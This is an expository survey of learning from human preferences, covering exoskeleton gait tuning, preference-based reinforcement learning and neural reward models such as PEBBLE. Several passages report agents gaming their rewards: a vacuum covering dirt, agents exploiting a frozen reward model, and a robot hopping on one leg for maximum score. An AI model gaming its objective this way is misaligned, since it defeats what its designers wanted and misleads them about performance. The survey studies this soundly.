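Fifteen people tested simulated driving and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 tested a real Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. In each test they answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain. All these differences were statistically significant. Before the questions,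 they had ranked the features by importance, which may have made their answers fit a weighted sum better. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines such questions with demonstrations and reports that information gain reduces wrong answers most at the beginning.

A weighted sum is also restrictive. If speed is the only feature, the best speed must be the highest or the lowest possible. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) therefore modelled the utility of a trajectory with a Gaussian process. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that this model is easier to compute than those of Houlsby and González, which work with pairs and so have twice as many dimensions. The Gaussian process also gives a utility for each trajectory, which a robot can use when planning.

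### Tuning an exoskeleton

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) tuned the Atalante exoskeleton for comfort by asking wearers which of two gaits they preferred. Many researchers tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, but this doesn't work for Atalante, which is made for people who cannot walk unaided and does all the walking itself. The paper's algorithm, CoSpar, uses Chu and Ghahramani's model. It samples a utility curve from the posterior, has the wearer try the gait with the highest utility on that curve, and asks whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Wearers had trouble remembering more than two gaits at a time. They could also suggest a longer or shorter step, which the algorithm recorded as a preference for the suggested gait over the one they had just tried.

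Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They then walked with the gaits that had the highest, middle and lowest estimated utility, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen once in 216 times if they had ranked the gaits at random. This was an easy test because the three gaits were far apart in estimated utility. One of the three people also tuned step length together with step duration, and then step length together with step width, and the rankings matched both times.

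CoSpar calculates the utility of every combination of settings, so it becomes too slow with more than a few settings. Six settings with ten values each have a million combinations. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this by drawing a random line through the best gait found so far. The algorithm calculates utilities only for points on that line and gaits already in its data. If the line has ten points, there are at most 68 such gaits by the 30th trial. In simulations, the logistic link function also worked better than the probit.

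Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, giving at most 29 comparisons, plus suggestions. The researchers then tested the gait with the highest estimated utility against four random ones, without telling the volunteers. Four volunteers preferred it every time, one three times out of four, and one only once.

That makes 20 out of 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that the algorithm learned something about most of the volunteers. But a gait can beat random ones and still be far from the best, and the researchers did not test another way of choosing gaits on the same people. They planned to study people with paraplegia, who may well prefer different gaits.

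The volunteers' preferences differed a lot. A measure that favours dynamic walking, in which the body's weight moves ahead of the feet, predicted every preference of two volunteers but only one in eight of another volunteer's. A measure that favours keeping the weight over the feet predicted all of that person's preferences. The researchers concluded that probably no single measure of a good gait would suit everyone. The differences are large enough that this seems sound even with only six volunteers.

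Comparisons have also guided medical treatment. In 2017, Yanan Sui, Yisong Yue and Joel Burdick tested a dueling bandit algorithm in a clinical trial of spinal cord stimulation. Like the Gaussian process methods, it used similarities between options to search a large set of possible treatments.

### Larger choices, conflicting tastes and automated judges

Other methods ask people a different kind of question or make different assumptions about them. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) extends the Gaussian process model to comparisons of more than two options. Each question then gives more information, but this would suit images better than gaits, which people have to try one after another. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models in which people can't distinguish options with similar utilities, and models in which one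 person has several conflicting utilities. The second kind could describe the car buyer who weighs fuel economy against comfort.

More recently, *Duel-Evolve* (2026) replaces the human judge with a language model, using the model's own preferences to search for better answers to a task. It fits Bradley–Terry utilities to the comparisons and keeps a posterior over them. The idealised version of its query rule is Double Thompson Sampling, which rarely compares answers that already seem poor. A language model can make far more comparisons than the 29 that each exoskeleton wearer gave, which removes the main reason for choosing every question so carefully. However, the search finds the answers that the model prefers, which are only as good as its judgment.

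## Reinforcement learning from preferences before deep networks, 2011 to 2016

From 2011, several groups of researchers tried to learn policies from comparisons instead of the numerical reward that reinforcement learning normally maximises. A policy has to choose an action in every state an agent may reach, whereas the exoskeleton wearers were tuning a few numbers that stayed fixed while they walked.

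### Putting a price on death

They did this partly because writing down a reward can mean inventing numbers that nobody can justify. Yufan Zhao, Michael Kosorok and Donglin Zeng faced this problem in 2009 with a simulation of chemotherapy. Every month, the learner sees the size of a patient's tumour, Y, and the toxicity of the treatment so far, X, and chooses a dose D between 0 and 1. Over the next month,

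Y changes by 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5), and

X changes by 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5),

where X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. Raising the dose shrinks the tumour and increases toxicity by the same amount. If the tumour starts at 1.5 and toxicity at 0.5, a full dose changes them to 0.98 and 1.25 after a month, while a dose of 0.1 changes them to 2.06 and 0.17. A tumour that reaches zero doesn't come back. The chance of dying within a month depends on the sum of the two numbers. It is about 2% when both are zero and about 16% when they add up to 2.2.

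To train a policy on this simulation, Zhao and colleagues had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the death of a patient. They noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Suppose a gentle treatment earns 10 points if the patient lives and kills 5% of patients, while an aggressive one earns 20 points and kills 15%. With a penalty of 60 for a death, the gentle treatment averages 6.5 points and the aggressive one 8. With a penalty of 100, the averages fall to 4.5 and 2. The learner switches to the gentle treatment when the penalty passes 75, and no medical fact determines whether the penalty should be above or below that number.

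Making the penalty for death infinite doesn't help. Every treatment with any risk of death would then have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the learner could not rank a treatment with a 1% risk above one with a 50% risk.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better. If the patient survives both, one is better if its maximum toxicity is no higher and the tumour it leaves is no larger. If one treatment has less toxicity and the other leaves a smaller tumour, or if the patient dies under both, the rule gives no preference.

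*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes other problems with rewards. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. In many tasks, the reward also has to guide the agent towards a distant goal, and this guidance is hard to add without changing the goal. The designer of a robot swarm may know what the whole swarm should do but not what reward each robot should get.

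### Which action made the difference?

If one six-month treatment is better than another, and the doses differed every month, the comparison doesn't show which month's dose made the difference. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has this problem when a reward arrives late, but the learner gets a numerical reward rather than only a preference.

Comparing single actions avoids the problem but is harder for the person, who has to foresee where each action will lead. Chess commentators make both kinds of judgment. They mark individual moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and also mark which side is better after a series of moves. The two judgments can disagree, because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and leave them in a bad position.

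Trajectories are also harder to compare when they start in different states. If one simulated patient began with a larger tumour, a bad outcome may be due to the tumour and not the doses. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons.

They sorted the existing methods by what each learns. Some learn a policy directly from the comparisons. Others learn a model that predicts which of two actions is better in a given state, and the policy takes the action that does best in these predictions. The rest, 11 of the 15 entries in their overview, learn a utility for trajectories or states and then look for a policy with high utility.

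### Inferring the policy a judge has in mind

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assumed that the judge has a good policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like it. The learner shows two short trajectories that begin in the same state. For every policy θ it considers, it calculates d(ξ,θ), the average distance between a trajectory ξ and the trajectories that θ would produce from that state. The distance adds up the differences in states and actions at each step. If θ is the policy the judge has in mind, the chance that the judge prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

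Φ((d(ξ₂,θ) − d(ξ₁,θ)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the judge errs.

Suppose σ is 1. Policy A's trajectories are on average 3 away from the left option and 4 away from the right one, so a judge with A in mind would choose the left option 84% of the time. Policy B's are on average 4 and 3.5 away, so a judge with B in mind would choose the left option 31% of the time. If the judge chooses the left option, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 2.7. The method tests whole policies against whole trajectories, so it doesn't need to identify which action led to the preference.

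There are infinitely many policies, so Wilson and colleagues sampled some from the posterior and used the most probable of these. They also tried two ways of choosing questions. In query by disagreement, they drew two policies from the posterior and asked about their trajectories if these differed enough. In expected belief change, they generated many possible questions and picked the one whose answer they expected to change the posterior most. Unlike volume removal, expected belief change gives a pair of identical trajectories a score of zero.

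They tested the method on four simulated tasks: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle, and driving a weak car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth (the mountain car task, a standard test in reinforcement learning). A program that had a good policy for each task acted as the judge, and the learner found the judge's policy in all four. In the mountain car task, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones, many of which compared nearly identical trajectories. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot with the pole, but hardly at all with the bicycle or the handstand, for which 25 random questions were enough.

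The program chose its answers with the same distance measure and the same kind of noise that the learner assumed, which made the test easier than it would be with people. A person might prefer a trajectory that reaches the goal by an unexpected route, and under this model that preference would be evidence for the wrong policies. Wirth and colleagues add that a sensible distance between trajectories is hard to define for many tasks, especially those with many state variables.

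### Racing policies against each other

A learner can also treat each policy as an arm in a dueling bandit problem. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with an evolutionary search, which generates a group of policies and uses the best ones to generate the next group. Selecting the best policies does not require knowing how much better they are, so comparisons can replace rewards.

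The algorithm picks the survivors by racing the policies. It runs each policy several times, has the resulting trajectories compared, and calculates how often each policy's trajectories beat another's. A tie or an incomparable pair counts as half a win for each. Once Hoeffding's inequality shows that a policy is clearly good or clearly bad, the algorithm stops testing it. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) had earlier used such races with numerical rewards.

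When policies beat each other in a cycle, there may be no single best one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore proved guarantees for approximately finding the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. In rock, paper, scissors, the set contains all three options.

This method assumes neither a utility nor a distance between trajectories, and it gives credit only to whole policies. But a comparison between two policies provides no information about a third, so every new group needs new comparisons. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 185 answers, so testing all 45 pairs in a group of ten policies could take over 8,000, and the search goes through many groups. Racing reduces this number, but Wirth and colleagues still conclude that the method needs many preferences. It is therefore much more practical when a program can compare the trajectories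 than when a person has to.

### Comparing actions with rollouts

The method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which Weiwei Cheng and the same co-authors first published in 2011, deals with the credit problem by controlling what differs between two trajectories. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a random policy and pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, try every action and then follow the current policy to the end. Repeat this several times. Each of these simulated runs is a rollout.
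3. For each pair of actions, check whether the rollouts that began with one are significantly better than those that began with the other. If so, record a preference for that action in that state.
4. Train a label ranker, which learns from these preferences to rank the actions in any state, including states outside the sample.
5. Make the top-ranked action the new policy's choice, and go back to step 2.

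The rollouts being compared start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any systematic difference must come from that action. Generating these rollouts requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

The label ranker trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions. With five possible doses, for instance, it needs ten classifiers. For each patient, every classifier votes for one of its two doses, with a weight that reflects its confidence, and the ranker chooses the dose with the highest total.

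An older method by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr used rollouts to train a single classifier to predict the best action. It could learn from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two good actions were about equal and three others were clearly worse, it could not use any of this information. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two methods on the mountain car and on a pendulum that the learner had to keep upright. The table shows the share of sampled states from which each method could learn.

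| Task | Number of actions | Best action only | All preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

A run counted as successful if the policy balanced the pendulum for more than 1,000 steps or drove the car out in fewer than 75. As the researchers increased the number of actions from 3 to 17, the older method succeeded less often, while the preference method's success rate hardly changed.

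The judge was again a program, which used the tasks' ordinary numerical rewards to decide which action was better. With five actions, 200 states and ten rounds, the learner could collect up to 20,000 preferences, too many for a person to judge. Each preference was based on up to 200 rollouts per action. The researchers also tried comparing just two random actions in each state and visiting more states. With the same number of preferences, the learner did about as well, though it needed more simulation. This approach would suit a human judge better, because a single comparison in a state is enough to be useful.

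In the cancer simulation, the learner had no rewards to average, so it counted how often each dose's rollouts won. This avoids the arbitrary −60, but it can favour the deadlier dose. Suppose that 15% of patients die after dose A and 5% after dose B, but A's survivors always have slightly smaller tumours and slightly less toxicity than B's. A then wins 85% of the comparisons. The rule for comparing two patients puts survival above everything else, but that priority is lost when wins are counted over many patients, because a death counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse outcome for a survivor.

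### Learning a utility from a robot's own experience

In *Preference-based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) aimed to train robots without a simulator. Their robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to estimate the utility of its behaviour, looks for a policy with a higher estimate, and demonstrates that one next.

Akrour and colleagues learn the utility of a policy from what the robot does. Learning it from the policy's parameters, such as the weights of the neural network that controls the robot, would be simplest, but a tiny change in a weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, so policies with similar weights may behave very differently. An algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. The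 trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of these shares. The same kind of ranking support vector machine that Joachims used for search results finds these weights.

Here are three invented trajectories, described with three clusters:

| Trajectory | Open floor | Touching a wall | Near another robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The expert first prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. The support vector machine gives the open floor a weight of 2.1, touching a wall −0.7, and being near another robot −1.4. Being near another robot has the most negative weight only because B spent so much more time near one than A did. The expert then prefers A to C. These two trajectories spend the same time on the open floor, so the difference must come from the other two clusters. The new weights are 3.3, −6.7 and 3.3. Only touching a wall now has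 a negative weight, and being near another robot counts as much in a trajectory's favour as being on the open floor. The weights learned from a single comparison are therefore rather arbitrary, and the learner corrects them as it receives comparisons between trajectories that differ in other ways.

The robot also has to explore, because a cluster it has never visited has a weight of zero. The 2011 method added a bonus for behaviour that differed from earlier demonstrations. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced this bonus with the utility that the expert can expect to have after choosing between the new trajectory x and the best one so far, b:

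average of max(w·x, w·b),

taken over all the weights w that fit the earlier answers. Suppose b is worth 5, and x is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. On average x is worth only 4, but the expert will keep b if x is bad, so the expected result is (8 + 5)/2, or 6.5. The robot would rather demonstrate x than a safe trajectory worth 5.5. Calculating this average exactly would take too long, so APRIL fits the support vector machine twice for each candidate, once for each answer the expert could give, and combines the two results.

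Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car and on a 12-month version of the cancer simulation, in which the policy could choose any dose between 0 and 1. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Because that method started with a good trajectory from the expert, it found an optimal policy in its second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average on the mountain car. APRIL received only a yes or no after each of its own demonstrations, but it performed as well after 15 of them on both tasks. A standard evolutionary search still performed much worse on both.

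These are very few answers for policies with 37 and 397 parameters. The judge was again a program that made no random errors. On the cancer task, it preferred the patient with the smaller final sum of tumour size and toxicity. This sum weights a unit of tumour size and a unit of toxicity equally and gives no separate weight to death. The experiment shows that APRIL can recover a trade-off from comparisons, but the researchers had chosen that trade-off arbitrarily.

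### The case for and against a utility

The main advantage of a utility is that the learner can use it to judge trajectories nobody has compared. After 15 answers, APRIL could score any number of new trajectories and show the expert only the most promising. A race between policies, by contrast, needs new answers for each new policy. This is a strong argument for learning a utility, because people's time is usually the scarcest resource in these experiments.

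A learned utility can also be reused to train new policies if it scores each state-action pair and a trajectory's utility is the sum of these scores. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can then maximise it like an ordinary reward. If the robot gets a heavier arm, the designer can train a new policy with the same utility, without collecting more preferences. This doesn't work with the action preferences of Fürnkranz and colleagues, because those depend on how the robot moves and on the policy it follows after the action.

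However, a utility puts all trajectories on one scale, and a judge's preferences may not fit one. For example, a patient might survive under any of three treatments. Treatment A has a toxicity of 1 and leaves a tumour of size 2. Treatment B has a toxicity of 2 and leaves a tumour of size 1. Treatment C is slightly better than A on both counts, at 0.9 and 1.9. Under Fürnkranz and colleagues' rule, B is comparable with neither A nor C. If "no preference" meant equal utility, A and C would both have to equal B, but C is better than A, so no utility can represent this rule. A doctor still has to choose a treatment, and any choice trades toxicity against tumour size. A utility makes that trade-off explicit, while a partial order leaves it to whoever chooses.

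A further assumption is that scores for separate states can be added up. A doctor may consider a third consecutive month of high toxicity much worse than the first. If the state contains only the current month's toxicity, no set of scores can represent this preference. The judge may also notice things that the learner's state description omits.

The experiments give little evidence of how much these assumptions hurt performance. In APRIL's tests, the program that judged the trajectories ranked them by a single number, which guaranteed a consistent scale. Real people may also make mistakes or change their standards. In 2013 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues published versions of their method that allow for mistaken answers.

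A few researchers did use human judges. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Andras Kupcsik and others in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The person compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10. The learner fitted a Gaussian process that predicted the utility of a handover from the settings of the robot's policy, so it could evaluate new settings without moving the arm. The average quality of the handovers over five trials improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 updates. But it is unclear how many comparisons this took or how close the result was to the best possible handover.

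By 2016, the utility approach had also become less dependent on simulators. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) presented a method that learned a utility and a policy together for tasks with continuous states and actions, without knowing or estimating how actions change the state. The method needed only a few preferences, but it still relied on a similarity measure between states that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas the neural reward models introduced in 2017 could learn which features of a state matter.

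## Neural reward models learned from comparisons, 2017 to today

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network as the reward model. The network takes images from a video game's screen, or readings from a simulated robot, and predicts a reward for each step.

### The training loop

The method consists of three processes that run side by side:

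1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the network predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of trajectory segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips of one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The learner refits the network to the answers, and the agent continues training on the new version.

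The learner trains three networks on different random samples of the answers and averages their predictions. To choose its questions, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions differ most.

The two clips usually begin in different states, so Christiano and colleagues told people judging Atari games to ignore how the agent got into its situation and look only at what happened in each clip.

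### The loss

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of the two segments. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment is

P(1,2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with each segment's total reward as its utility. The learner chooses the network's parameters to minimise

loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(1,2) + μ₂ · log P(2,1)],

where the outer sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person preferred the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they called the segments equal, both are 1/2. This is RankNet's loss with a sum over steps in place of a page's score.

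In this model, a person almost never makes a mistake when the difference is large. But real people sometimes give a wrong answer even to an easy question, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 · P(1,2) + 0.05. The table shows the effect when the first segment has the higher total:

| Difference in total reward | Chance of preferring the first segment | With 10% random answers | Loss if the person prefers the second | With 10% random answers |
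|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The adjustment has little effect on close pairs. For a pair with a difference of 10, it reduces the loss for a wrong answer from 10 to 3, so one mistake by the person has much less influence on the network.

A single answer about an Atari segment gives equal credit to all 25 of its steps, because the loss has the same slope with respect to each step's predicted reward. The network learns to distinguish the steps only over many comparisons. In Pong, for example, images of the ball passing the opponent will appear mostly in preferred segments, while images of the ball in midfield will appear in both preferred and rejected ones.

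Comparisons can't determine the zero point of rewards, or of any other utilities, so the researchers shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also stopped runs from ending early, such as when a robot falls over, because early endings would have given the agent information about the task. This probably also avoided the problem that, when runs can end early, adding a constant to the reward at every step encourages the agent to stay alive if the constant is positive and to end the run quickly if it is negative.

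### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds for each. For comparison, a program answered other sets of questions with synthetic labels, always preferring the segment with the higher true reward.

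On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk to the right, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the network also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this instruction helped.

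Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never matched it. The human judges gave 5,500 answers per game, and on most games these worked about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward, but the human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

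These 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.6%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The results from human labels are less certain than those from synthetic labels, because each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight robot tasks.

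The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos. The results are good evidence that comparisons can teach a behaviour without a written reward function, but not that an untrained person could teach it as quickly.

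### Why the questions have to continue

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. The most important failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward network had seen only early, clumsy behaviour, so it learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless, repetitive rallies. If the comparisons had continued, a person would have seen these rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored.

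Comparing single moments instead of clips also worked much worse on the robot tasks. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length. When they replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, the robots learned much less well, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random, a discouraging result after the earlier work on query selection with simpler models.

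*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objects that the method needs thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the agent trains. The Pong result suggests that the supervision is hard to avoid, so later researchers mostly tried to reduce the number of labels.

### Adding demonstrations

In some games, an agent that starts by acting randomly never does anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of a human player, then improved its play using a reward model trained on comparisons. In some experiments, they also added comparisons without asking anyone, by assuming that a clip of the human player was better than a clip of the agent's early play.

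They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly synthetic. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward, agents made no progress from comparisons alone but learned when they also had demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

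The agents also beat the human player in Pong and Enduro, but that player averaged a losing score of −8 in Pong and was fairly weak at Enduro. Scores also depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Without demonstrations, the agent of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on BeamRider, compared with 0 and 10,000 for the 2017 agent, which had somewhat fewer labels.

Contractors also answered the questions in one set of experiments. Their answers worked better than synthetic labels only on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. Simulated errors at this rate did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

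The rest of the difference came partly from what people chose to reward. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. The contractors may have been trying to help, as the people who judged Ant did, but here the agent learned the wrong thing from their hints.

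A judge who always prefers the higher-scoring clip also gives little information about the size of its lead. The network can learn to distinguish a 1-point lead from a 90-point lead only if other comparisons connect the clips through rewards of intermediate size.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a well-trained reward model from the beginning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

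In the earlier Pong experiment, the reward model had been trained only on early behaviour, whereas in this one an agent had already reached a good score by training with the reward model. A reward model can evidently be accurate on the behaviour of the agent it was trained with and still be wrong about behaviour that a different agent discovers.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When the person kept comparing clips during training, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but new answers corrected the model. The person could correct it because the loopholes produced visibly bad play. Further comparisons would probably help less if the person couldn't recognise the problem in a 1.7-second clip. The researchers could also check the game's score, but in a task without one, a rising predicted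 reward would look like success.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of questions by making better use of the agent's experience. The 2017 method used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the agent's latest behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms work well with a changing reward but waste a lot of data. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic, which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

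The stored rewards become outdated whenever the network changes. Suppose an early version of the network gives a robot a reward of 1 for lunging forward, and a later version gives it −1 after people have rejected clips of the robot falling. If the stored steps keep the old reward, the agent continues to learn that lunging is good. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. An earlier agent by Ibarz and colleagues did the equivalent by calculating rewards with the current network each time it reused old experience.

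PEBBLE also has the agent explore before anyone answers a question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. During this first phase, the agent gets a reward of

log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the neighbours are the states it has already visited. The reward is high in unfamiliar states, so the robot learns to move in many different ways, and the first questions are then about clips that differ noticeably.

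With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward in three simulated running and walking tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even though some tests gave it 2,100 labels. Part of PEBBLE's advantage comes from its stronger learning algorithm, but on the four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further.

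Robot arm tasks needed far more labels. Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 for tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and up to 50,000 for opening a drawer. At four seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 56 hours.

The program that gave the synthetic labels also made no mistakes. This matters because PEBBLE normally requests labels for the pairs whose outcome is hardest for its network to predict. Like volume removal, this rule favours nearly identical clips, which a program can tell apart by their exact rewards but a person can't. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark in which both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did much worse once the simulated judge made errors.

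In PEBBLE's tests with people, the researchers acted as the judges. They taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, instead of the 900 used in 2017, and the four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They also found that a standard hand-written reward had taught a two-legged robot to walk on one leg while earning the maximum score. After 200 comparisons, the robot used both legs. PEBBLE probably does need fewer comparisons than the 2017 method, given the large drop from 900 to 50, but nobody ran the two methods with the same judges and the same standard for a good backflip.

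### Control tasks since PEBBLE

In 2022, Jongjin Park and colleagues extended PEBBLE with SURF, which uses the reward model's confident predictions to label additional pairs. It also makes new training examples by cropping segments that people have already compared. Both techniques save human time, but confident predictions that are wrong add errors to the training data.

In the same year, Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh instead trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that it needed only a few comparisons to adapt to a new one. In simulated robot arm tasks, this reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of 20. They also trained policies with human users and tested the method on a real robot arm, which makes their study stronger evidence about practical use than most work with synthetic labels.

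SENIOR, a 2025 method, is designed to choose questions that people can answer. It selects segments in which the robot moves noticeably and in different directions. It also rewards the agent for exploring rarely visited states that the current model rates highly. Its tests included six tasks in simulation and four on real robots.

### Guarantees for learning from trajectories

None of the neural methods comes with a proof that the agent will find a good policy. Researchers have proved guarantees only for simpler problems. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what was to their knowledge the first limit on regret. They assumed a finite number of states S and actions A, trajectories of fixed length, and a utility U that adds up over the steps. They also assumed a linear link function:

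P(1,2) = 1/2 + U(1) − U(2),

with utilities scaled so that the probability stays between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm describes a trajectory by how often the agent took each action in each state. A trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of these counts, so linear regression can estimate the weights from the stated preferences and the differences in counts between the compared trajectories. The algorithm keeps a posterior over both the weights and the effects of actions. For each comparison, it draws two samples from this posterior, computes the best policy for each, and runs both policies to produce the two trajectories.

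After T steps, the average regret of both policies together grows no faster than

S · √(2 · A · T · log A),

once T is large enough. With ten states and five actions, this is about 40,000 after a million steps. If each trajectory has ten steps, the agent will have made 50,000 comparisons by then, each with a regret of at most 1, so the limit is hardly lower than the worst possible result. After 100 million steps it is 400,000 out of a possible 5 million. Since the proof applies only in the long run, even these figures are not guaranteed at any particular time.

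Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small simulated problems with synthetic preferences. It clearly beat an older preference-based method and came close to an algorithm that saw the true rewards. In one problem, the agent could settle for a small reward near the start and miss a larger one further away. Most versions learned better there with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because the noise helped them avoid getting stuck on the small reward.

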